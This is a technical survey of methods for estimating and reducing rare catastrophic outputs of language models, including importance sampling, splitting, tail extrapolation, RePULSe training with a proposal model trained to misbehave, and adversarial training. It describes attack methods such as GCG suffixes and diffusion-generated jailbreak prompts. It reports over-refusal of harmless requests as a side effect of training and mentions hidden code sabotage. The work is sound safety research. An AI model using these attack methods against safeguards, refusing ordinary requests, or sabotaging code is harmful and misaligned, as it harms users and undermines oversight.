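P(event) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(level K | level K−1)

An event with probability one in a million could be divided into six levels, each reached by one in ten of the runs that reached the previous level. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and repeats this for each level. The product of the six fractions estimates the event's probability. After 6,000 partial runs, this estimate has a relative standard error of about 23 percent in the ideal case, where the copies behave independently. Six thousand plain samples would almost certainly not contain the event.

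A language model's partial reply rarely has a measurable distance from catastrophe, so there are no obvious levels. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues instead sorts partial replies into groups at several checkpoints. It gives each group about the same number of continuations by copying replies in small groups and dropping some from large ones, then divides each group's total probability among its new members. This keeps the estimate correct on average for any grouping, even a random one, but the estimate's precision depends on the grouping.

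Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters, using 14,336 samples per estimate. For one opening sentence, about a million plain samples gave a 1.24 in 100,000 probability of a toxic story. The best version of the method grouped partial stories first by the model's internal activations and later by their toxicity scores. Its estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, and it was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Poor groupings were less efficient than plain sampling, at 0.38 times its efficiency for toxicity scores alone and 0.18 times for random groups.

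The million plain samples behind the reference contained only about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a standard error of nearly 30 percent, so the agreement with it is less exact than it looks. Individual estimates were also noisy, with a standard deviation across runs of 2.0 in 100,000 even for the best version, which is larger than the probability itself. The proposal method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, so in this test it was less precise than plain sampling with the same budget, which would have a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000.

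Wu and Hilton studied a different setting, in which the prompt is random, the model always picks its most probable token, and the event is that it picks one particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to this problem by moving through the model's internal activations instead of its text. A natural measure of distance from the event in activation space is how far the target token's score is below the leading token's.

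The tests used models with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Methods that search over prompts often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. An earlier activation method from Wu and Hilton tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and its estimates were sometimes far too low. It samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so any error in the tail of that fit carries over to the estimate. The choice between the two activation methods depends on which error is worse, and someone checking for catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates.

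*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that repeatedly modifies one output. At each step, it cuts the text at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. The model's own probabilities cancel in the correction for this preference, so the method needs only the model's outputs and the ability to continue from a partial one. For an 8-million-parameter story model, the method estimated how often the text is unusually hard to read, and reached densities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million plain samples could. Re and colleagues later averaged over the possible next tokens at each step, instead of relying only on the token drawn, which reduced the variance of such estimates by a median of 12 percent.

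The method depends on a score that changes gradually and a chain of modifications long enough to visit every relevant kind of text. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their single-token events with slightly more computation than their own method used, it found none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare exceedances, offers a way to estimate losses beyond the worst one sampled. For many distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

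P(L > u + z | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how slowly the tail falls off. If a fraction ζ of losses exceeds u, then for a tail level α below ζ:

VaR_α = u + (σ/ξ) · ( (α/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1 )

ES_α = (VaR_α + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

The second formula holds only for ξ below 1. When ξ is 1 or more, very large losses are common enough to make ES infinite, so no ceiling on it can hold. When ξ is 0, the excesses follow an exponential distribution and ES is VaR + σ. When ξ is negative, the loss has a maximum.

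As an example, suppose 1 percent of an agent's runs lose more than $10, with σ = $5, and the evaluator wants ES at α = 0.0001:

| Shape ξ | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $33 | $38 |
| 0.2 | $48 | $64 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $200 |
| 0.8 | $253 | $1,248 |
| 1 | $505 | infinite |

The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate precisely. With k losses above the threshold, the estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.15 for 100 such losses and a true ξ of 0.5. Two standard errors either side of 0.5 give a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and ES ranges from $64 to $1,248 across those values.

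A score with a fixed maximum can't have an infinite ES. A positive ξ implies a tail with no maximum, so a positive ξ fitted to such scores must be wrong somewhere beyond the data. Extrapolation also assumes that the unseen losses continue the pattern of the observed ones. In the running example, every sampled bad reply has a loss of 1, so fitting a curve to those losses can't reveal a separate group of outputs with a loss of 1000.

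Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over prompts instead of losses. They start from the probability that each test prompt produces a particular harmful output. These probabilities vary between prompts even if no sampled output is harmful, and the largest ones show how the risk grows with the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. This line implies that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the probability level that the top 1/n of prompts exceed.

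Suppose the top one in 100 prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases in prompts shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of around 0.017. The fitted curve also gives an ES across prompts, because ES is the average of VaR over all levels up to α. At α = 0.001, the ES is about 0.0012, or twelve times the 10⁻⁴ threshold. With only 1,000 test prompts, that figure comes almost entirely from extrapolation.

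In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest output probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts were too low in 72 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

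Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, computed directly from the model's token probabilities. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling to estimate the probability that a reply would contain a key term. In that test, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability of harm above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Their forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They split the rewritten requests at random, 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent for deployment, so most "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests in the evaluation set.

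Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption is false when attackers change their prompts after each failed attempt or when users find new uses for a model.

### Access, cost and assumptions

| Method | Access | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs | About 100/p samples for a 10 percent error | The test prompts match real use |
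| Less cautious copy as proposal | Model weights | Building and tuning the copy | The copy produces every important kind of harm |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights | A training run for each event | The guiding score rises on every route to the event |
| Weighted ensemble | Internal activations, for the best version | Nearly as many samples as plain sampling | Early text predicts later harm |
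| Modifying outputs repeatedly | Outputs continued from partial text | Hundreds of millions of tokens in the main test | A gradual score and a long enough chain |
| Splitting in activation space | Model weights | Many small moves for each target token | The fitted activations match the real ones in the tail |
| Forecasting over prompts | A probability of harm for each prompt | Hundreds of prompts, and many samples for each if token probabilities aren't enough | Future prompts resemble test prompts |

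An outside evaluator without the weights can sample, select risky prompts, forecast, or, if the provider allows continuations, modify outputs repeatedly. A developer with full access has more methods to choose from, and the best one depends on how rare the event is. For probabilities above roughly one in 10,000, plain sampling is usually practical and needs the fewest assumptions. Around one in a million, a proposal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Below that, few methods other than a proposal or splitting are practical.

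### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Suppose the running example has two kinds of catastrophe, dangerous instructions and hidden sabotage in code, each with a probability of 5 in ten million. A proposal trained on dangerous instructions produces them in 20 percent of its outputs but produces sabotage in only one output in a billion. In a test of 10,000 outputs, about 2,000 contain dangerous instructions, each with a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 2 percent. The estimated ES is 1.04995, so the model passes a limit of 1.05 even though its true ES is 1.0999.

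The estimator is still correct on average. The sabotage has a weight of 500, so in the one test in 100,000 where it appears, the estimate jumps to about 0.05. All the other tests give a stable estimate that is half the true probability. Repeating the test doesn't help, and the usual warning sign, unequal weights, is absent because all the sampled catastrophes have the same weight. Yang and colleagues likewise say of their own method that an evaluator can't tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers routes that were never sampled.

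Liu and colleagues measured an error of this kind. They built two proposals for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability rose to 2.9 in 10,000, but the estimates from the two proposals were 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000, about 60 percent too low. Estimates from weighted ensemble samples, which come from the original model, were mostly within a few percent of the true value after the same change. An evaluator who knows that the definition has changed can build a new proposal, but an evaluator who has never thought of hidden sabotage has no reason to build one for it.

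This makes importance sampling better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If an estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 20 times the true value. An estimate of one in a million is therefore strong evidence that the true probability is at least one in 20 million, even if the proposal distribution is poor. No similar bound limits how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

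Drawing half of the outputs from the original model and calculating weights against the mixture keeps every weight at or below 2. This prevents the jump to 0.05 but hardly helps find the sabotage, because a sample of 5,000 outputs from the original model would contain it only 0.25 percent of the time. Using a separate proposal for each kind of harm is more useful. If a second proposal finds catastrophes that have very large weights under the first, the first estimate was too low. Agreement between proposals is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, particularly if they were all built from the same examples of harm.

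Splitting can also miss harm that appears only at the end of an output. If sabotaged code looks normal until its last line, the partial outputs that lead to it get no extra copies, so splitting finds the sabotage no more often than plain sampling would.

The grader's mistakes also affect every method's estimate. If the grader never detects sabotage, the estimated probability of sabotage is zero under any proposal. If the true catastrophe rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, the measured rate is about eleven times the true one. A proposal tuned to that grader may produce mostly harmless replies that the grader flags, so a person should read a sample of the outputs that contribute most to the estimate.

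## Training on tail outputs that ordinary sampling would miss

A proposal distribution that finds catastrophic outputs for an estimate can also supply them for training. Zhao and colleagues' RePULSe trains two models together. The model under training, π, generates replies for ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposal model, q, generates bad replies to the same prompts, and the update lowers their probability under π. Greenberg and colleagues' cross-entropy sampler also oversamples the tail, but by changing the training conditions, whereas RePULSe keeps the same prompts and changes how the replies are drawn.

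### The target distribution

For each prompt x, Zhao and colleagues define a target distribution σ that favours replies with low reward. They consider two versions, written here with L as the negative of the reward:

threshold: σ(y | x) is proportional to π(y | x) · 1{L(x, y) > η}

smooth tilt: σ(y | x) is proportional to π(y | x) · exp(κ · L(x, y))

The threshold version of σ is π restricted to replies with a loss above η. If η is the prompt's VaR and no losses tie there, σ is the prompt's own Q*. But Zhao and colleagues use the same η for every prompt, so the amplification varies. On a prompt where one reply in a million has a loss above η, σ makes those replies a million times as likely, while a tail reweighting at α = 0.01 makes them at most 100 times as likely. σ also gives a prompt that fails half the time the same total weight as one that fails once in a million replies, whereas a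 Q* pooled across prompts would give the first prompt 500,000 times as much.

The smooth tilt has no cap either, and it depends heavily on the scale of the loss. If all the replies in the running example answered a single prompt, catastrophes would make up 2 percent of σ at κ = 0.01 and 99.8 percent at κ = 0.02.

Zhao and colleagues preferred the tilt because the threshold did worse in limited tests. They suspect the threshold provides too little training signal for the proposal. If no sampled reply exceeds η, there is no signal, and if several do, the target ranks them only by their probability under π. The tilt always pushes the proposal towards the worst replies found so far.

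However, the tilt penalises some reply on every prompt, even when all the replies are harmless. Suppose five harmless replies to a question about blocked drains have rewards of 2.5, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. At κ = 10, within the range that generally worked best, the first reply gets 97 percent of the weight (if π and q give all five the same probabilities), and training makes it less likely.

### Lowering the probability of bad replies

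The policy update combines an ordinary reward term with a tail term, whose weight is γ:

θ ← θ + b · ( E_π[(r − baseline) · ∇ln π] − γ · E_σ[∇ln π] )

The tail term doesn't fade as failures become rarer. Let p(x) be the probability that π's reply to x exceeds the threshold η. Then

E_σ[∇ln π] = E_π[1{L > η} · ∇ln π] / p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x) = ∇ln p(x)

Each step therefore lowers the logarithm of p, whereas an ordinary penalty lowers p itself, with a gradient that shrinks as p does. In the simplified model of the fading signal, each halving of p took twice as long as the one before, but now every halving takes the same time. Going from one in a million to one in a billion takes no longer than going from one in a thousand to one in a million, provided the proposal keeps producing the bad replies. With the smooth tilt, the tail term is the gradient of ln E_π[exp(κL)], which is κ times an entropic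 risk measure.

Zhao and colleagues first tried an update that compared each reply from σ with the average reward under σ. This raised the probability of replies that were bad but not the worst, and the model quickly learned to produce them. Using the average under σ as the baseline is the same mistake as using the tail average instead of VaR in the ES gradient. The final version lowers the probability of every reply drawn from σ.

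### Training the proposal

The proposal q is a full language model, which can start as a copy of π. Training it reduces KL(σ ‖ q), the divergence that also determines how many samples importance sampling needs. This divergence is large if q misses any kind of reply that σ includes. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ σ), can be fairly small even if q produces only one kind of harmful reply.

Since q never matches σ exactly, each sampled reply gets a weight of π · exp(κL) / q, divided by the sum of the weights for the same prompt. Dividing by the sum avoids calculating the constant that makes σ add up to 1, but introduces some bias. The weighted replies are then used to train q and to lower probabilities under π. The target σ uses the current π, so its probability shifts to other failures as training removes the first ones. In limited tests, a target based on the original model did worse.

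A proposal can also collapse onto a single output. If all the replies sampled for a prompt are identical, a simple loss raises that reply's probability further, which makes identical samples more likely next time. Zhao and colleagues observed this failure and chose a loss with a second term that cancels the first when all the samples are identical. The two losses did about equally well in a small test, but the simple one did worse on larger tasks.

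### A test with exact probabilities

For the small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 on the single prompt "This man is a", with replies of at most two tokens. A reply counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the replies were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad reply by adding up the model's probabilities.

In this experiment, the probability of bad outputs soon levelled off under the standard methods, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE. RePULSe kept lowering it, to a much lower final level, with nearly the same average reward as the other methods. Because this result doesn't rely on sampling to measure a rare event, it is direct evidence that the tail term works as intended.

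However, average reward is a weak check on quality here. The test didn't penalize drift from the original model, and typical replies after training included "member member" and "contributor contributor", which scored well on the toxicity classifier. With a strong drift penalty, the replies were more natural, such as "world leader". RePULSe was still less likely to produce bad words than REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the drift penalty).

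### Tests on larger models

The main experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some adversarial. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold under which most replies were clearly unacceptable on inspection.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
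| Bad reply | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test replies per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tail level α in the ES test | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Effective tail sample per run | 5 | 30 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE (with and without the extra penalty), and a version of RePULSe that used π as its own proposal. Every method had the same number of samples. RePULSe used half of its samples for the proposal, so π got half as many updates, from two passes through the prompts instead of four.

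Even so, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the probability of a bad reply. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low probabilities of bad replies. The advantage was larger when all methods had the same number of updates. Using ES in place of the probability of a bad reply led to similar conclusions, although an average over five tail replies per run is very noisy.

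Zhao and colleagues chose the tail levels in the ES test so that rewards in the tail would be similar to those of the bad replies. The levels therefore also indicate how often bad replies occurred, which was roughly once in 10,000 for the smaller model and a few times in 1,000 for the larger one. The experiments support the method at these rates, which ordinary sampling can still check, but not at one in a million.

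Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to build a suffix that provokes a chosen reply. They picked ten held-out prompts by hand, added a ten-token suffix to each, and sampled 1,000 replies per prompt. An attack succeeded if any of the 1,000 replies was bad, so it would succeed 63 percent of the time on a prompt with a one in 1,000 probability of a bad reply. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate. With only ten prompts, each one changes a run's success rate by 10 percentage points, so the result is promising but too coarse to measure robustness.

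### Where RePULSe may not work

Strong drift penalties kept the models close to their starting points, so training could nearly converge with little compute. With weaker penalties, training takes longer and the lost updates matter more. RePULSe could then still beat methods with the same number of updates, but it was far behind those with twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect it to catch up with enough training, but they lacked the compute to test this.

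Catastrophic outputs pose a harder problem, because an already safe model gives the proposal q little to learn from. If q starts as a copy of a model with a one-in-a-million catastrophe rate, its first batches will probably contain none. The tilt can still move q towards catastrophes that resemble milder harms, as threats resemble rudeness, but it is less likely to move q from rudeness to hidden sabotage in code. Starting q from a less cautious copy of the model, like those Angell and colleagues used for estimation, might help, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

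### Searching for prompts instead

Adversarial training looks for prompts that make harmful replies likely, then trains the model to refuse them. Searching through text takes a lot of computation, so many methods perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. These methods use gradients to find small changes that make a harmful reply more likely.

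*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that these methods protect the model on the prompts in the training set but cover too little of natural language. A model may resist an elaborate attack but comply with the same request in the past tense. The paper targets the distribution of natural prompts and replies, restricted to harmful replies. This target has the same form as Q* for a yes/no loss when α equals the probability of harm, except that the base distribution is human text instead of the model's own output.

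To sample from it, they start with a harmful reply and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that could have led to it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best against the model, and apply embedding perturbations to those. The results for Llama-3-8B show both the benefit and the cost:

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Diffusion attack succeeds | Answers safe requests that sound dangerous |
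|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Embedding and text attacks | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts and perturbations | 36% | 32% | 46% |

The diffusion attack generates prompts the same way the training method does, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity between training and test. But training on a wider range of prompts did help. Raising the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54 to 22 percent. The choice of prompts also mattered. Among models that answered safe requests equally often, those trained on the 16 most effective prompts stopped 78 percent of attacks, compared with 39 percent for those trained on the 16 least effective.

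Adversarial training can also give more weight to the worst cases it finds. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does this with WARDEN, which minimises the worst-case average loss over distributions close to the training examples in KL divergence. This weights each example by an exponential of its loss, like RePULSe's smooth tilt. When applied to one base method on Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44 to 21 percent. A version for Llama-3-8B stopped every attack in the test but scored only 65 percent on 40 harmless queries.

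The search used in adversarial training may find a prompt that reliably produces a catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether users send that prompt once a day or once a century. The probability that the search produces the prompt is usually also unknown, so the developer can't compute an importance weight for it or include the failure in an estimate of ES under P. The developer must instead choose how much weight to give the failure. If found prompts make up a tenth of each batch, training weights them as if they were a tenth of traffic, which may be one reason for the excessive refusals.

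RePULSe keeps more of this information. Its prompts come from a fixed dataset, and both models can calculate the probability of any reply, so the importance weights π/q can also estimate how likely each prompt is to get a harmful reply.

### Moving weight to cases nobody sampled

RePULSe and adversarial training both need to find a bad case before they can train on it. Another approach is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the sets in use. The tail reweightings form one such set, but with a finite sample they give weight only to sampled outputs, whereas a Wasserstein set can include distributions that also give weight to unsampled ones.

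The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the sample. Suppose 100,000 sampled replies include no catastrophe, but one harmless reply is at distance 1 from an unsampled reply with a loss of 1000. With a radius of 1/100,000, an adversary choosing a distribution from the set can move all of the harmless reply's probability, also 1/100,000, to the catastrophe. This adds 0.01 to the average loss. If the catastrophe were at distance 10, the adversary could move only a tenth of that probability, adding 0.001.

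*Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2020) uses Wasserstein sets to account for rare failures in networks such as power grids, where past data include few of the possible combinations of broken parts. In a small example, the resulting solutions were much better than those based on the sample alone.

The result depends on how the developer measures distance. Subramanyam and colleagues show that if all different cases are equally far apart, the adversary uses only the sampled cases and the single worst case. In their example, the resulting solution is never better than one that ignores the uncertainty. For text, counting changed words would put "mix these chemicals" close to "never mix these chemicals", and an English request far from its Welsh translation. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*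 (2026) also warns that the chosen distance measure may not match how people judge similarity.

Choosing the radius is also difficult. Subramanyam and colleagues give a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but it grows with the square root of the number of possible cases. For two-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 and a sample of 100,000, the radius is about 380 times the largest distance between any two replies. A set that large contains every distribution over those replies, so the guarantee is uninformative for a language model.

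Even with a good distance and radius, the adversary has to know the loss of replies nobody has sampled. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this problem with an approximation. They train on pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred, and add a penalty for how steeply the loss changes around each pair:

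average loss + ρ · √(average squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the data)

This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the training data, but a catastrophe that looks nothing like the data has no effect on the penalty. The experiments used reward models to choose the preferred replies and were designed to simulate a shift in preferences, not to test rare harms. On a test of instruction following with a 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 0.55, the Wasserstein version 0.62, and a version that only reweights existing pairs 0.74. Reaching unsampled cases therefore gave no advantage over reweighting on this test.

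Wasserstein sets can also make training too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies them to errors in the reward model instead of to unsampled text. Training against the worst plausible rewards reached a peak score of 0.79 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. The paper's alternative, which compares the policy with the best policy under the same plausible rewards, reached 1.43. Lowering every policy's reward by the same amount doesn't change that comparison.

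### What to monitor during training

The proposal's outputs should cover many kinds of harm throughout training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker trained alone drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even from varied starting prompts, while one trained together with its target stayed more diverse. A developer can sort the proposal's outputs by type of harm and count them at regular intervals. If a type disappears, the developer should check whether π has stopped producing it or q has stopped sampling it, for example by training a new proposal on that type alone.

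The weights need checking as well. For normalised weights w_i, the effective number of replies is 1/Σw_i², which is 1.06 out of five in the blocked drain example. A low value may come from the tilt, which is meant to favour the worst reply, or from a mismatch between π and q, so the log should record exp(κL) and π/q separately. It should also record the unnormalised losses, because otherwise a batch whose worst reply is only dull looks the same as one that contains a catastrophic reply.

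Ordinary performance can get worse while every safety measure improves, as happened with the repetitive two-token replies and the refused harmless queries. The developer should therefore track answers to harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, and have people read some of them, because average reward alone would not have revealed the "member member" problem.

Finally, the proposal is a model trained to misbehave. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious harm if someone released or stole it, although they note that training on a negated reward would produce a similar model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) recommends keeping attacker models, their prompts and their training records in controlled settings for authorised testing. Early checkpoints of the proposal need at least as much protection as the final one, because the proposal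 generally produces fewer harmful replies as the model it follows becomes safer.

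## Judging a claim that tail risk is under control

After training and testing a model, a developer may report that its ES at level α is below some limit d. A customer, auditor or regulator usually can't repeat this work, but they can calculate how much the test could have shown, starting from the number of samples.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose n independent samples contain no catastrophe. If each sample has probability p of being catastrophic, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−np), which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds 3/n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the rule's use in medicine, where statisticians advise doctors to report such a limit for complications that have not yet occurred.

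In the running example, suppose 100,000 samples contain no loss above 1, so the estimated ES at α = 0.01 is 1.0. Larger losses could still have a total probability of three in 100,000. If all of them were as bad as possible, ES would be

1 + 999 · (3/n) / α = 1 + 999 · 0.003 = 4.0

| Clean samples n | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on ES |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.6% | 577 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 31 |
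| 100,000 | 0.003% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.3 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.00005% | 1.05 |

Certifying a limit of 1.05 takes about six million samples without a catastrophe. A model with one catastrophic output in ten million has a true ES of only 1.01, but it has a 45 percent chance of producing at least one catastrophe in six million samples. The developer would then need about 9.5 million samples in total, with no second catastrophe.

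The calculation assumes that no loss can exceed 1000, that the sample contains no losses between 1 and 1000, and that the samples are independent. It still covers unseen losses between 1 and 1000, because the formula treats every loss above 1 as a loss of 1000. If the samples are 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, they are not independent. Three prompts in a thousand could then lead to a catastrophe every time and still be missing from the test, so the upper limit on ES is about 300 instead of 4.0.

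*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published safety benchmarks. Requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1 percent harm rate below 5 percent, so AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, is large enough to test for that rate. But a clean run on AdvBench is 77 percent as likely at a harm rate of one in 1,000 as at half that rate, so it does little to distinguish the two. By the same formula, it takes about 4.6 million clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold in favor of a rate of one in two million over one in a million.

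*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that, for long agent runs, a clean record limits the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do. Even if the runs are independent, a limit of three in 100,000 on the chance of catastrophe per run allows a 26 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 runs.

### Upper limits when losses vary

If the sampled losses vary, the evaluator needs a limit on the whole loss distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of exceeding any threshold is at most the share of samples above it plus

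ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the worst case, this extra probability ε all sits at the maximum loss M. If ε is at most α, then

ES_α(L) ≤ (ε/α) · M + (1 − ε/α) · (estimated ES at level α − ε)

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to check whether heuristics written by a language model perform much worse than the ones they replace. The check requires a new heuristic fixed in advance, a fresh sample, and a known maximum for how much worse the heuristic can perform, because rare severe cases may be missing from the data.

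The DKW limit is valid for any distribution of losses no greater than M, but it is very loose in the tail. For the clean sample of 100,000, ε is 0.0039 and the upper limit on ES is 388. With fewer than about 15,000 samples, ε exceeds α = 0.01 and the limit is the maximum loss of 1000.

Other inequalities make better use of the tail. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves one whose error depends on the effective tail sample αn and on ES. Solving it for the running example gives an upper limit of 12.6. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derive limits that were tighter than an earlier standard in most of their tests. The same clean sample can support an upper limit of 4.0, 12.6 or 388, all at 95 percent confidence. A high limit may reflect a crude method instead of a dangerous model, but a reader given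 an estimate of 1.0 without a limit has to assume that the sample missed nothing.

### Why the maximum loss matters

All these limits depend on M, and a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) states the theorem for confidence intervals. Suppose a method always gives a bounded interval for the mean of at least one distribution. If the possible distributions are restricted only to having finite moments, then for some of them the method's chance of covering the true mean is arbitrarily close to zero. ES is never below the mean, so a valid upper limit on ES would also be a valid upper limit on the mean, and the theorem rules out both.

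To see how the proof works, suppose a method gives an upper limit of 4.0 on ES for the clean sample of 100,000. Now add an output with probability one in a billion and a loss of 100 million. About 99.99 percent of samples don't contain it, so the method gives the same limit as before, but ES has risen by 10⁻⁹ · 10⁸ / 0.01 = 10. Making the output rarer and its loss large enough can push ES above any finite limit in the same way. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) works through a further consequence, that the data can't give a reliable limit on an estimate's expected error either.

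Instead of assuming a maximum loss, an evaluator can assume how fast the tail falls off. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives limits for unbounded losses whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a known scale σ. When the sample contains no catastrophe, the limits depend mostly on this assumption. In the running example, σ must be at least about 190 to allow a loss of 1000 with probability one in a million. The standard deviation of a clean sample is 0.14, so an evaluator who used that number for σ would rule out catastrophes by assumption.

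### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses limits of this kind to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before each user's message. The developer lists candidate prompts, runs each on the same validation data, and keeps those whose upper limit on risk is acceptable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every prompt kept is acceptable. The developer can then pick the most helpful one.

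The method covers ES by calculating an upper limit on every quantile of the loss and averaging those limits over the worst fraction α. It requires a bounded loss and independent samples from the distribution the model will be used on. It also has to correct for testing several candidates. With 20 candidates and no catastrophes, for example, the limit on p rises from about 3/n to 6/n, and the upper limit on ES in the running example rises from 4.0 to 7.0. *C-SafeGen* (2026) makes a similar correction when it certifies a set of generation settings at once.

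In the main safety experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts on a chatbot with 11 billion parameters, using 3,500 user queries. They required a toxicity score of at most 0.05 for at least 92.5 percent of replies, with 95 percent confidence. The prompt with the highest average reward broke this limit on held-out data. Its reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster. The prompt their method selected met the limit.

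This was a limit on VaR at α = 0.075. The other experiments limited the average error of generated code, the median toxicity of replies to hostile prompts, and the inequality of losses in medical summaries, so none tested the ES version. A sample of 3,500 is also small for rare harms, since a harm with a rate of one in 1,200 would be missing from it about 5 percent of the time.

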